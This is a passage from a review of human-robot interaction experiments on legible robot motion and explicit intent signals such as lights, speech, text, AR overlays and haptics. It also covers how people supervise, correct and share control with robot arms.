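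The only hint that signals matter more when things happen quickly comes from the participants' own walking speed. Among distracted participants, Social Momentum reduced acceleration by about 0.12 m/s² for slower walkers and 0.25 m/s² for faster ones. Among attentive participants, the reduction was significant only at the faster pace, at 0.17 m/s². This result is exploratory, and the overall test of whether speed changed the effect was not significant.

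### Where along the path to signal

The standard legibility score gives the most weight to the start of a movement. This suits an arm reaching across a table, because a person can see the whole movement. But a robot crossing a restaurant travels much farther, may start behind the customer, and often has to pass other tables before it reaches the right one.

*Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, 2022) drops the early weighting and instead weights each point on the path by how well a particular restaurant customer can see it. The researchers showed 300 people online videos of a simulated robot waiter approaching one of two tables, filmed from five seats at one of the tables. Viewers moved a slider to show how sure they were that the robot was coming to their table. From these responses the researchers calculated the "envelope of readiness", the final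 stretch of the path during which the viewer's guess stays correct. This measure suits a waiter because a customer needs to be ready when the food arrives and gains little from a correct guess that they later abandon.

The customer in the seat with the worst view could see about 25% of the ordinary legible path and about 44% of the one planned for that seat. Paths planned for a particular seat gave viewers in the two worst seats a longer envelope of readiness, and at one of the two tables they did the same for the middle seat. Viewers who could see the robot's whole approach did not benefit. Paths planned for one seat also tended to work less well for the others at the table. Faria's group had the same difficulty when one robot poured water for three people.

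When the robot was coming to the viewers' own table, people in three of the five seats became unsure more often with the planned path than with the ordinary one. In one seat, this happened 0.81 times per video with the planned path and 0.38 times with the ordinary path. Many of these moments came just after a sharp turn, when the robot was closer to the right table, as the observer model requires, but briefly pointed somewhere else. When asked how they had judged the robot's goal, 158 people mentioned its direction of movement and 92 its eyes or where it was looking, but only 63 mentioned its distance from the tables. The model's measure of efficiency depends on distance, so it may be based on the wrong cue for a robot on wheels. If they were the waiter, 88 people said, they would make their path clear by going straight.

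Taylor (2024), in *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, analyzed these data further and found that later moments on a path influenced people's understanding more than earlier ones, even on unambiguous paths. She then tested the timing of signals with a Fetch, a one-armed wheeled robot. The robot moved among six goals while 32 people tried to infer where it was going, with and without a distracting task.

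Some of the routes began in an area where the robot could hardly make its goal clear. For example, a robot may have to drive between two nearby tables to reach four others behind them. If it veers left at once to indicate the far left table, it seems to be heading for the near left one. It would do better to stay in the middle and signal after it has passed the near tables. On these routes, people were confident of the right goal for longer when the robot signaled later, whether or not they were distracted. Taylor concludes that a robot in such an area should concentrate on not suggesting the wrong goal.

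Another experiment from the same year seems to favor early signals. In *Legibot*, Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024) designed a planner for service robots that predicts the path an observer would expect the robot to take to each person in the room. It then steers the robot in a direction that resembles the expected path to the intended person and differs from the paths to the others. In their test, 132 people watched videos of a simulated Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, approaching one of two people in a restaurant. Each viewer saw only one planner, either the legible one or the same one without its legibility terms. The videos showed the first three quarters of the path in three parts. After each part, viewers said whether the robot was coming to them or going to the other person, or that they weren't sure.

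More viewers of the legible path than of the ordinary path were right in the first and second parts (p < 0.0001 for both), but not in the third (p = 0.53), by which time the ordinary path was just as clear. The researchers combined the three parts into a score between 0 and 1, with the first part counting for 55%. The score's confidence interval was 0.75 to 0.85 for the legible planner and 0.5 to 0.6 for the ordinary one. They had hoped for a score between 0.8 and 1, so they describe the paths as legible but not highly legible.

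The two results are compatible. Pepper had only two people to choose between and nobody in the way, so it could signal from the start without suggesting anyone else. Taylor's robot could not do this in the ambiguous area. Amirian and colleagues also give early answers extra weight in their score, while Taylor looked at how long people stayed confident. A robot that plans its signals should probably first find the places on its route where it can single out its goal, then signal at the earliest one the person can see.

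No one walked in either restaurant experiment. Amirian and colleagues also ran their planner on a real Pepper in their laboratory, but only to demonstrate that it worked. They warn that the planner can produce zigzags when it goes too far in avoiding paths that resemble the wrong ones. Such a path might inform a viewer at a computer but cause someone carrying a tray toward the robot to stop.

The hallway experiments suggest that, for people on foot, signaling "early" means early in the encounter rather than early in the robot's journey. The robot planned only three seconds ahead, during which it covered at most 1 m, and gave the most weight to the beginning of that stretch.

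### Several pedestrians at once

When there are several pedestrians, the robot has to choose a side for passing each one, and these choices can conflict. Moving right to make room for one person may put the robot in front of another. The 2018 planner handles this by estimating everyone's apparent choices together and looking for a movement that fits all of them.

Mavrogiannis and colleagues tested this planner in a crowded laboratory in 2019 and described the experiment in their survey, *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021). The robot moved among 105 participants, three at a time, in a confined space. To compare strategies, the researchers measured how sharply people accelerated, how much they turned unnecessarily, how direct their paths were, how close the robot came to them, and how entangled everyone's paths became. The 2026 hallway experiments use the first two measures.

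Entanglement is the measure specific to groups. It is low when people and the robot pass one another with few direct confrontations, and according to the survey, it is related to legibility when several walkers share a space. It has the same ambiguity as conflict-resolution time, because low entanglement could mean that people understood the robot's intentions or only that the robot chose an unobtrusive route.

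Testing three pedestrians together instead of one makes an experiment more realistic but harder to interpret, because each participant also reacts to the other two. A person may step left because of the robot or because a neighbor did. Three people who walk together also don't provide three independent observations, so for some purposes the 105 participants count as 35 groups.

According to the survey, laboratory studies of robot navigation often use encounters that are too simple or too specific, while studies in public places contain so much uncontrolled activity that it is hard to tell what caused an effect. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on measures, scenarios or robots. The 2026 hallway experiment used a simple encounter, in which one person met one robot head-on at the sound of a gong and met it again within half a minute. Goyal and colleagues are now preparing to run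 their system in their own academic building, where people will come around corners, walk in groups and sometimes fail to notice the robot.

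## Experiments comparing motion with lights, projections, text and speech

In the hallway experiments, the robot showed which side it would pass on by moving to that side, so people may have benefited from the extra room as much as from the information. An intent display is a signal added to the robot's motion, such as a light, a projected arrow, a spoken phrase or a headset overlay. It separates the information from the extra room because the robot can give it without changing its path. If a robot can announce "turning left", it is not obvious why it should also bend its path to show its intent.

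Pascher and colleagues (2023), in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, reviewed research on signals ranging from exaggerated paths and gaze to lights, screens and augmented reality. They found that a robot often also has to get a person's attention, report its own state or tell the person what to do, before or after conveying its intended motion. A curved path is poorly suited to any of these. They also found that few papers specify what kind of intent the robot is meant to convey, which makes their results hard to compare.

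### Four kinds of signal on the same robot

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared four communication channels on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. They filmed 78 clips of about ten seconds in which the robot came to a crosswalk, prepared to turn, passed a pedestrian or started to move. Within each scenario, the robot's path stayed the same and only the signal changed.

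In an online study, 210 people watched ten clips each. After each clip, they predicted the robot's next action from six options: turn left, turn right, go straight on, give way to the pedestrian, stand still or do something else.

| Signal | Example for a left turn | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 14% |
| Body motion | Leaning, twisting or pointing the arm to the left | about 44% |
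| Lights | A light on the left | about 58% |
| Speech | "Turning left" | about 82% |
| Text | "TURNING LEFT" on a display | about 88% |

People did significantly better with each signal than with none (p < 0.001). Those who saw no signal did no better than chance (17% correct), but they were fairly confident, at about 4.7 out of 7.

Body motion tripled accuracy but significantly lowered confidence, to about 4.2. This may be an improvement for someone walking near a robot, since being unsure and right nearly half the time is probably safer than being confident and usually wrong. Text and speech raised confidence above 5.5. Average trust was about 4.5 without a signal and just over 5 with text or speech, but the differences in trust were not significant.

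The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of words. The spoken and written phrases nearly repeated the answer options, so people identifying a left turn only had to match "TURNING LEFT" to "Turn Left". The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos, which made text and lights easier to see than they would be on a real robot across a street.

The body motion, however, may have been less legible than it could have been. The researchers based the postures, such as a bow or a crouch for giving way, on animation and earlier work with robots, but did not optimize them for legibility. The robot also never exaggerated its path. The results therefore show that plain words are clearer than reasonable but untuned postures, but not how words would compare with a path planned to reveal the robot's goal, which most of the experiments in earlier sections tested.

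### Lights and projected arrows

A light can signal left or right, but people have to know what the signal means. An arrow projected on the floor needs less interpretation because it appears where the robot is about to go. *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?* (Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos, 2021) compared the two by showing 229 people online videos of a mobile robot that projected arrows, flashed lights or gave no cue.

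People did not find it socially acceptable for the robot to give no cue, and in most conditions they found the arrows more acceptable than the lights. Hetherington's thesis, *Design and evaluation of nonverbal motion cues for human-robot spatial interaction*, reports that people found the cues most acceptable when they showed both the robot's path and its goal, rather than just one. These ratings measure acceptability, so they don't establish that arrows helped people predict the robot's behavior better.

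The thesis also describes an experiment on motion alone, in which a robot gave way to a pedestrian at a doorway by slowing down, turning or backing away. People found backing away the most acceptable. Backing away signals that the person can go first and also clears the doorway, which a light can't do.

Lights have a clearer benefit for robots that can't easily show intent with their bodies. A drone can fly sideways or backward without turning, so the way it faces is a poor guide to where it will go. In *Communicating directionality in flying robots*, Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015) asked people to predict where a drone was heading and found that three of their signal designs made the predictions faster and more accurate than no signal. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) reports that May and colleagues found people felt more comfortable passing a robot with indicator lights than one that showed its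 direction by gaze.

At a shared table, the difference between lights and motion seems small. In the block-sorting experiment described earlier, LeMasurier and colleagues tested three motion signals and three light signals. A light on the robot's arm near its hand seemed the most noticeable and least confusing of the six, but the differences were not significant. The signal's position may have mattered more than its type, because people were already looking at where the hand was working.

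### The same signals on video and in a museum

Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested signals from a wheeled robot with a strip of colored lights around its base. In half of the trials, the robot used only the lights. In the others, a NAO, a small humanoid robot, rode on top and communicated with speech, gestures and head turns. After each signal, people chose what it meant from six options. The researchers analyzed answers from 97 people who watched videos and 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich who watched the real robot.

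| Message | Light signal | Correct with lights | Correct with NAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is about to turn | Yellow light sweeping along the strip | 33% | 77% |
| The robot wants attention | White pulses | 39% | 85% |
| Something has gone wrong | Red pulses | 77% | 91% |

These percentages combine the online and museum answers, and all three differences are significant (p < 0.001). The red light did well because people already associate red with warnings. The yellow sweep imitates a car's turn signal, but most people didn't recognize it on a robot. The answer options also left out the direction of the turn, so some of the 33% may not have known it.

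In another scene, a forklift blocked the robot's way, but the six answers people could choose from did not include a blocked path. When they saw the red lights, 77% of people chose "error", compared with 54% when the NAO pointed at the forklift and asked people to move it. The lights seemed to work better, but someone who understood the NAO's request could reasonably have answered that the robot was trying to get attention.

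When the NAO pointed without speaking, only 28% chose "error". This was the only scene that separated speech from the other cues. The NAO combined words, gestures and gaze in all the other scenes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

The average legibility score, the share of correct answers, fell from 0.65 online to 0.35 in the museum, with the largest drop for the lights. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that noise, distractions and different viewing angles made the signals harder to read. Online participants could also replay the videos, whereas museum visitors saw each signal once, in groups of 5 to 30.

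The size of the drop is uncertain because the averages don't fit the results for separate messages well. The NAO's overall average was 0.55, although at least 77% of people understood it in each row of the table. Both can be correct only if almost everyone misunderstood the remaining messages. The drop itself is more believable than its size, and it suggests that Cohen's figures for text and lights would also be lower on a real street. Cohen and colleagues warn that online videos may make explicit signals seem more effective than they are. Neither experiment shows whether understanding of a legible path would drop as much.

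### Adding a message to the robot's movement

In the experiments so far, people mostly watched a robot and chose an answer. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, had 12 people walk across a room while a small wheeled robot crossed their path at a right angle. The robot prioritized the person's progress in some crossings, where it tended to yield, and its own progress in others. People had to work out which before they reached the crossing point, while remembering numbers for arithmetic questions at the end of each walk.

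Each participant wore a small vibrating device. One long vibration meant that the robot would go first, and three short ones meant that the person should. The researchers taught participants these signals beforehand and checked that each person could tell them apart.

The robot used one of three methods. With the simplest, it only avoided collisions and did not predict what the person would do. With "motion only", it predicted how the person would respond to its movements, so it slowed down earlier when it meant to yield. With "motion and message", it could also send a vibration. Participants did 20 crossings with each method, and the researchers analyzed the last ten.

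| Measure | Motion and message | Motion only | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passed in front when the robot meant to yield | 94% | 72% | 33% |
| Person passed in front when the robot meant to go first | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Length of the person's path when the robot meant to yield | 6.42 m | 6.62 m | 6.79 m |
| Length of the person's path when the robot meant to go first | 6.64 m | 6.68 m | 6.91 m |
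| Trust, out of 7 | 6.58 | 4.58 | 3.33 |

Motion worked fairly well when the robot meant to yield, because people could see it slow down. When the robot meant to go first, people did no better than chance, probably because a robot that won't yield looks, until quite late, like one that hasn't started to slow down yet. The vibration message resolved this ambiguity. Averaged over both kinds of crossing, people chose correctly about 92% of the time with the message and 61% with motion alone.

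The message improved people's choices much more than it shortened their paths. People walked at most 20 cm less than with motion alone, and this difference was not significant. A person who guesses wrong can still step around a small, slow robot without walking much farther.

The comparison also did not test the most legible motion possible, because the planner chose movements that it predicted would make the encounter efficient and did not directly maximize legibility. The robot also reacted to the person, so it might not wait for someone who hung back, even when its plan was to yield. Che and colleagues noticed that bold walkers soon learned that the robot would slow down for them, while timid ones kept their distance, so the robot had less need to slow down.

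The planner applied a small penalty to each message, so the robot tended to stay silent when it started much closer to the crossing point than the person did, or much farther away, because it was then obvious who would cross first. This makes people less likely to tire of the signals and start ignoring them, though the experiment was too short to test that.

### Showing the planned path in a headset

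An augmented-reality headset can show where a robot's arm will move by drawing the planned movement over the wearer's view of the room. A vibration can signal who goes first, but it can't show this path. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, had 32 people judge whether a Baxter arm would hit any of the blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 movements in three ways.

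With the headset, people saw a trail of virtual arms along the planned path and could walk around to see it from different angles. With a monitor, they saw the same trail in a computer model of the scene and changed the view with a keyboard and mouse. Without a display, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

| Measure | Headset | Monitor | No display |
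|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Average time per judgement | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | Not comparable |
| Workload, out of 100 (lower is better) | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 37.9 | 28.3 | 38.9 |

The headset was significantly more accurate than both alternatives and significantly faster than the monitor. The 2017 paper mistakenly reports the time saved as 62%, which is the ratio of the two times (11.95 to 19.39 seconds). The journal version, *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (2019), corrects the saving to 38%.

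People were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than with no display (p = 0.065), although the monitor showed the same planned path as the headset. Seeing the path in its real place therefore seems to matter. With the monitor, people had to match a picture to the table in front of them, and many found the controls cumbersome.

Everyone did the task without a display first, so practice may have improved their results with the headset and the monitor. Practice can't fully explain the headset's result, because the monitor also came later and improved accuracy much less. The researchers alternated the order of the headset and monitor, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

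Even a very legible reach might not help with this task. An observer can infer from a bend in the path which of two cups the robot is reaching for, but not whether its forearm will hit a tower of blocks on the way. The headset gave more detailed information than legible motion is meant to convey, as did the overlay in the handover experiment, which showed where a robot's grasp would miss.

In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) tested headset displays while participants did their own work. A drone flew between workstations where participants threaded beads, and anyone whose station it visited had to move at least 2 m away until it left. In a 2019 seminar talk with the same title, Wei reports that 60 participants were split evenly across five conditions and had eight minutes to make as many strings of beads as possible.

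One headset display drew the drone's route as lines, with timers showing when it would reach and leave each stop. A second sent an arrow ahead of the drone along its path, and a third turned the drone into a large floating eye that looked toward its next stop. All three significantly improved people's efficiency compared with a headset that showed nothing. The display with lines and timers did best and made the drone's intentions clearest.

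According to Wei, only these three designs improved efficiency significantly. The remaining design, a kind of radar, showed where the drone was relative to the person. Knowing a robot's current position is apparently not enough to decide whether there is time to finish a string of beads. The timers were better suited to that decision. A path can't easily convey the same information, because even a perfectly clear route doesn't show how long the drone will stay.

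A phone can show similar overlays without a headset. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a study in which 58 people viewed a mobile robot's destination, route and safety zone on a phone. They scored 86.5% on questions about what was happening and what would happen next. The university says the overlay made people significantly better at anticipating the robot, but it gives no score for people without the overlay, so the 86.5% alone doesn't show an improvement.

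### What each channel costs

Legible motion needs no extra hardware and no shared language, and people can see it from many directions. But it takes time or space, and the robot's other tasks limit how it can move. For example, a four-legged robot can't easily bow to a pedestrian while carrying a tray. Cohen and colleagues point out that body motion can also mislead when a robot walks one way while its arm works in another.

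Speech reaches people who aren't looking at the robot, but they have to understand the language and hear the robot over any noise. Daniel Szafir, who worked on the drone experiments, mentions in an interview in VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers* that speech also reaches everyone nearby, including people the message doesn't concern. Speech suits simple plans, such as a left turn. Rosen and colleagues note that a robot could hardly describe the angle of every joint during a reach, and people would struggle to follow if it did.

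People can read text only if they know the language, are close enough and are on the right side of the robot. Lights are cheap and visible from farther away, but people may understand little from them until they learn what they mean, as the yellow sweep in the museum shows. Projected arrows are easier to interpret, but sunlight can wash them out, and people or objects can block the beam.

A monitor or phone makes people look back and forth between the screen and the robot, and a phone also takes up a hand. Headsets avoid both problems, but they are expensive to give to everyone who might walk past, and some of Walker's participants found them uncomfortable. Rosen's headset had a small field of view and drew virtual arms in front of real objects that should have hidden them. More information can also make a display worse. Szafir's group tried virtual walls around the drone's future path but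 dropped them after trials because they cluttered people's view.

A vibrating device is useful when people's eyes and ears are busy, but it works only for people who wear one and know what its vibrations mean. This makes it more practical for warehouse staff than for the public.

Most of these comparisons don't show how well the channels work for busy people. Cohen's and Schreiter's participants only had to interpret the signals. The distracted pedestrians in the hallway experiment still benefited from the robot's movement. But they had earbuds in and their eyes on a phone, so they might well have missed a spoken announcement or text on the robot.

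Another difficulty is deciding what the robot should say. A scripted phrase is reliable only if the designer has foreseen the situation. *CoRI* (2025) addresses this with a method that generates messages for robots that physically assist people. In its user study, 16 people experienced generated messages, scripted messages and no messages over 18 trials each. Participants answered questions about whether they could predict the robot's next action and whether the robot had made clear what they should do. The second question matters when a robot is about to touch someone, because the person may know where the robot's arm is going but not whether to lift their own arm.

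### Signals that agree and signals that conflict

In Cohen's experiment, people were no more accurate when the robot gave two matching signals, such as leaning left while displaying "TURNING LEFT", than when it used text or speech alone. Accuracy with text was already 88%, which left little room for improvement. Confidence was highest, at about 6.1, when two explicit signals agreed.

The observer model predicts a similar result. In the earlier example with two cups, when the robot was halfway through a direct reach, an observer was 71% sure that it was reaching for the right-hand cup, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. Suppose the robot also lights a lamp on the right, and the observer knows that the lamp is correct nine times out of ten. If the lamp and the reach count as independent evidence, the lamp multiplies the odds by nine, and the observer becomes 96% sure.

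With the lamp, bending the path raises this only from 96% to 98%, compared with a gain of 11 percentage points without it. A legible path therefore helps much less when people have a clear light to go by. But if they can't interpret the light, it doesn't change the odds, and bending the path helps as much as it does without the lamp.

Che's results fit this pattern. A second signal is most useful when people would otherwise misread the first, and the vibration helped most when the robot meant to go first, an intention its motion left unclear.

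If the lamp lights up on the wrong side, the observer divides the odds by nine instead, and the probability of the right-hand cup falls to 21% with the direct reach and 34% with the bent one. The observer would mostly believe the lamp, but with less certainty when the movement clearly contradicts it.

Cohen and colleagues showed people conflicting signals, such as a robot turning its body left while its text announced a right turn. Confidence fell, and it fell further when body motion contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. The researchers had expected a stronger effect, but confidence did not fall below the level with no signal, and trust was only slightly lower. This is somewhat concerning because people should ideally become cautious when a robot contradicts itself, and those who saw no signal were much more confident than their accuracy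 justified.

The order of the signals may also matter. Che and colleagues used their model of human behavior to simulate a robot that announced it would go first and then slowed down to let the person pass. The simulated person believed the message at first and gradually changed their mind as the robot slowed. This is a prediction, not an observation of real people, and the experiment did not include deliberately false messages. Such conflicts could easily arise by accident, though, since a robot may announce a plan and then have to change it when someone gets in its way.

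## Experiments in which people supervise or steer the robot

A person supervising a robot mostly needs to know whether to step in. If legible motion lets them see the robot's goal sooner, they should stop wrong movements sooner and leave right ones alone. These two predictions need separate tests because someone who simply comes to trust the robot more will interrupt fewer movements, right or wrong. So far, experiments in which a person and a robot steer together support the prediction that people leave right movements alone. The main experiment on correction timing found no benefit from legible motion.

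### Correcting a robot arm by hand

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it placed 64 colored shapes, each of which belonged in the hole of the same color. Participants could take hold of the arm at any time and guide it. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it placed more shapes correctly. In fact, the arm followed prepared paths, and everyone received the full bonus.

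The robot was either competent, heading for the right place in 75% of its movements, or incompetent, doing so in 25%. In half of the errors it headed for a hole of the wrong color, and in the rest for a spot near the right hole. The arm moved predictably, legibly or illegibly. When it moved illegibly, it started toward holes it was not going to use. Ten people saw each of the six combinations of competence and motion.

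The researchers expected people to correct legible movements earlier and to give the competent robot more leeway. The results supported neither expectation.

| Motion | Average time of correction, competent robot | Average time of correction, incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 13.5 s (14% of the path left) | 14.3 s (5% left) |
| Legible | 13.6 s (16% left) | 14.8 s (4% left) |

People corrected the competent robot significantly sooner than the incompetent one, whether its motion was legible or predictable. At each level of competence, they corrected legible motion later on average, but by half a second at most. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of a robot that usually succeeded, and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail.

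The average correction times include corrections to movements that would have succeeded, so a person can lower the average by grabbing the arm too hastily as well as by spotting a real error. An earlier average therefore does not necessarily mean better supervision.

The researchers caution that ten people per condition may have been too few to detect an effect of legibility. They also treated each correction as independent, although each person made many. But the timing of the corrections suggests another explanation. On average, people stepped in after the arm had covered between 84% and 96% of its path. By then, almost any path shows which hole the arm is heading for, so they had probably known the goal for some time.

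Participants had little reason to hurry, because the promised bonus depended on where the shape ended up, not on how early they corrected the arm. Half of the errors were also near misses, in which the hand came down just beside the right hole. A legible path helps people tell one hole from another, but it can hardly reveal such a small error early on.

### Needed and unneeded corrections

Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement of which movements needed correcting. The effect of the robot's competence is harder to establish. The paper reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's errors and 2.8% of the competent robot's, and that they needlessly corrected 2.0% of the incompetent robot's error-free movements and 9.8% of the competent robot's.

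These rates don't match the paper's counts. The 30 people with the incompetent robot saw about 1,440 movements that would have failed and 480 that would have succeeded. At the reported rates, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper lists 1,411.

The numbers fit much better if the paper swapped two labels. It reports that 11.3% of errors went uncorrected and that 4.1% of uncorrected movements were errors. If people instead missed 4.1% of the 1,440 errors, they missed 59, which is 11.6% of the 509 movements they left uncorrected and close to the reported 11.3%.

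On this reading, people missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's errors and 7.1% of the competent robot's. This is the opposite of the paper's conclusion, but it is what the researchers had predicted. The share of right movements that people corrected would then not differ significantly between the two robots. On either reading, the paper found no significant effect of legible motion on any of these rates.

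Legible motion did affect how people corrected the incompetent robot. People who used more force tended to place the shape slightly more precisely when the arm moved predictably (a correlation of 0.18), but not when it moved legibly (0.01). The difference is significant, but even the stronger correlation is weak. The difference matters mainly to engineers whose robots learn from corrections, since they often assume that a more forceful correction is a more careful one.

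### What prompts people to step in

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) looked for features of a movement that predict when people will correct it. They used 3,585 corrections from the same placing task. The paper reports 120 participants, twice as many as the 2025 paper.

The researchers trained a model to predict, at each moment, whether a person would already have intervened. It used seven features of the movement, including the legibility score, the distance to the goal and how efficiently the hand was approaching the goal. They then removed one feature at a time and retrained the model to see whether its predictions got worse.

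Removing efficiency made the predictions worse for most stages of the movement. Removing the measure of whether the hand was moving straight toward the right hole also made them worse, but only for corrections in the middle of the range studied. Removing the distance to the goal improved the predictions. The paper does not list legibility among the features that mattered.

This is only weak evidence that people ignore legibility. The legibility score and the efficiency measure both depend on path length, so the model could recover much of the same information from the other features. The researchers also calculated the score for the hole where the shape belonged, so it is low both when a movement is ambiguous and when it is clearly heading for a wrong hole. A supervisor should respond very differently to these two cases.

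Corrections in the first 70% of the path made up 6.5% of the data, too few to analyze separately, and many people waited until the very end to make one.

Supervisors in other studies also seem to wait for visible trouble. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks, and all of them tended to take over when its progress stalled. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices overseeing a mobile robot relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping. Some participants gave the robot a certain amount of time to solve a problem before stepping in. A legible path gives people information much earlier, but they may not act on it if they are used to waiting for a failure.

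### Steering a robot that shows its guess

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. If two objects lie in almost the same direction, direct assistance looks the same for both. The person then can't tell whether the robot has inferred the right one, so they have to keep steering.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, had the robot show its guess through the way it assists. At each moment, the robot compares possible movements and picks the one with the highest value of:

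λ · [ log π(a | G\*) − log π(a | G′) ] − d(a, G\*)

Here a is a possible movement, G\* is the object the robot infers the person wants, and G′ is the other object that the movement fits best. π(a | G) is the probability that a person heading for object G would make that movement, and d(a, G\*) is the distance to G\* remaining after the movement. The bracket is large when the movement fits G\* much better than any alternative. The weight λ sets how much this clarity matters relative to progress, and λ = 0 gives standard assistance.

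In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two objects that were close together. Each person did five trials with each of three values of λ. The researchers paused each trial halfway and asked whether the robot had understood the person's intention and which object it had inferred. Participants later rated each kind of assistance from 1 to 10.

| Assistance | Said the robot had understood | Named the inferred object correctly | Intuitiveness | Collaboration |
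|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (λ = 0) | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| Medium legibility (λ = 5) | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| High legibility (λ = 10) | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

With standard assistance, people named the right object barely more often than chance. Both legible settings made the robot's guess almost obvious, and people steered significantly less. Compared with the medium setting, the higher one did not significantly improve understanding or reduce effort. Some participants found the higher setting too assertive and preferred the medium one, although its movements were slightly less clear.

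### Less steering, but a longer reach

Liu and colleagues then had 15 people steer a real arm toward one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, five times with standard assistance and five with legible assistance. Control effort, the average strength of people's joystick input, was 27% lower with legible assistance (p = 0.004). Average ratings out of 10 rose from 5.08 to 8.25 for intuitiveness and from 5.28 to 8.17 for collaboration.

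With legible assistance, the reach took 12% longer, 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91 (p < 0.001). Judging by the test statistic, each of the 15 people was slower on average. Unlike the tea-order experiment, this study measured the extra time the longer path takes.

The 27% somewhat overstates how much work people saved. If the researchers averaged joystick input over the whole reach, as they did in the simulation, a longer reach lowers the average even if the person does the same amount of steering. Multiplying average effort by average duration suggests that total input fell by about 18%.

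Liu and colleagues argue that an extra second is worthwhile for people with motor impairments, who find steering tiring. That seems reasonable for someone who picks up a few objects at a time. A 12% delay would be harder to justify on a production line, where an arm may repeat the same reach all day.

### Letting go is not the same as stopping

This study shows that people let go sooner when the robot has understood them, but not that they stop it sooner when it hasn't. In the simulation's high-legibility condition, participants said that the robot had understood in 99% of answers and named the inferred object correctly in 99%. The robot must therefore have guessed right almost every time, so people had hardly any mistakes to catch. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test confident wrong guesses, and that legible assistance could make these more noticeable but also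 harder to ignore.

Their rule for sharing control shows why this matters. The combined movement is:

a = β · a_H + (1 − β) · a_R

The person's command is a_H, the robot's is a_R, and β is the person's share of control. β starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.2 when the robot is fully confident and close to its inferred goal. If the robot reaches that point while heading for the wrong box, and the person pushes the joystick in the opposite direction with both commands at full strength, the arm keeps moving toward the wrong box at 60% of its top speed (the robot's 0.8 minus the person's 0.2). The robot then updates its guess from the person's input and should eventually stop opposing them, but the person may have to struggle against it first.

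In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people compared several ways of sharing control with a robot. They complained that one method often resisted their inputs and that another kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. A robot that exaggerates its motion toward a wrongly guessed goal could easily provoke both complaints, though neither is about legible motion in particular.

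Exaggerated movement can also lead people to correct a robot that is right. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) used exaggerated assistance to teach people which joystick movements the robot could interpret most easily. Eight of the nine people who received this assistance adapted after one or two attempts. The ninth never did, and pushed against the robot's guidance to go straight to the goal. The researchers suggest adding written instructions that explain why the robot is changing the person's path.

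### Displays that reveal the robot's guess

A display can also show the robot's estimate of what the person wants. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) showed people the probability the robot assigned to each goal. Both the 25 online participants and the 10 who steered a real arm gave significantly less input with the display. The paper concludes that people are more likely to intervene when the robot is wrong and to let go when it is right. But the reported tests compare only the overall amount of input, so they support the claim about letting go better than the claim about intervening.

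*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people correct a robot's wrong guesses about their goals. In the study, 25 people moved groceries and sorted recycling with a robot arm that showed its guess on a screen, spoke it, or did neither. With either kind of feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's real goal for significantly more of the time and changed less often. People may have corrected wrong guesses sooner, or steered more clearly so that fewer arose. The study did not measure how quickly they reacted to a particular mistake.

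In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020), 27 people steered a robot arm while wearing an augmented-reality headset. They left the controls alone for significantly more of the movement when the headset showed both the goal the robot had inferred and its planned path, but not when it showed only the goal. This may be a problem for legible motion, which reveals the goal by taking a path that people don't expect.

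In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021), ten people steered a robot arm while playing a game on a separate screen. Showing the robot's likely goals in a headset overlay, rather than on the game screen, did not significantly reduce the time they spent steering. Adding a wristband that squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed help did reduce it (p < 0.01). Legible movement has the same weakness as the overlay, because a supervisor who is busy elsewhere won't see it.

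### A direct test of early stopping

A direct test of early stopping would need a robot arm that sometimes moves straight toward the wrong place, and participants with a reason to stop it early. The arm could sort parts into two bins that stand close together, and the color of each part would show which bin is correct. Participants would press a button to stop the arm. They would lose points for every centimeter the arm traveled in a wrong movement and for every correct movement they interrupted.

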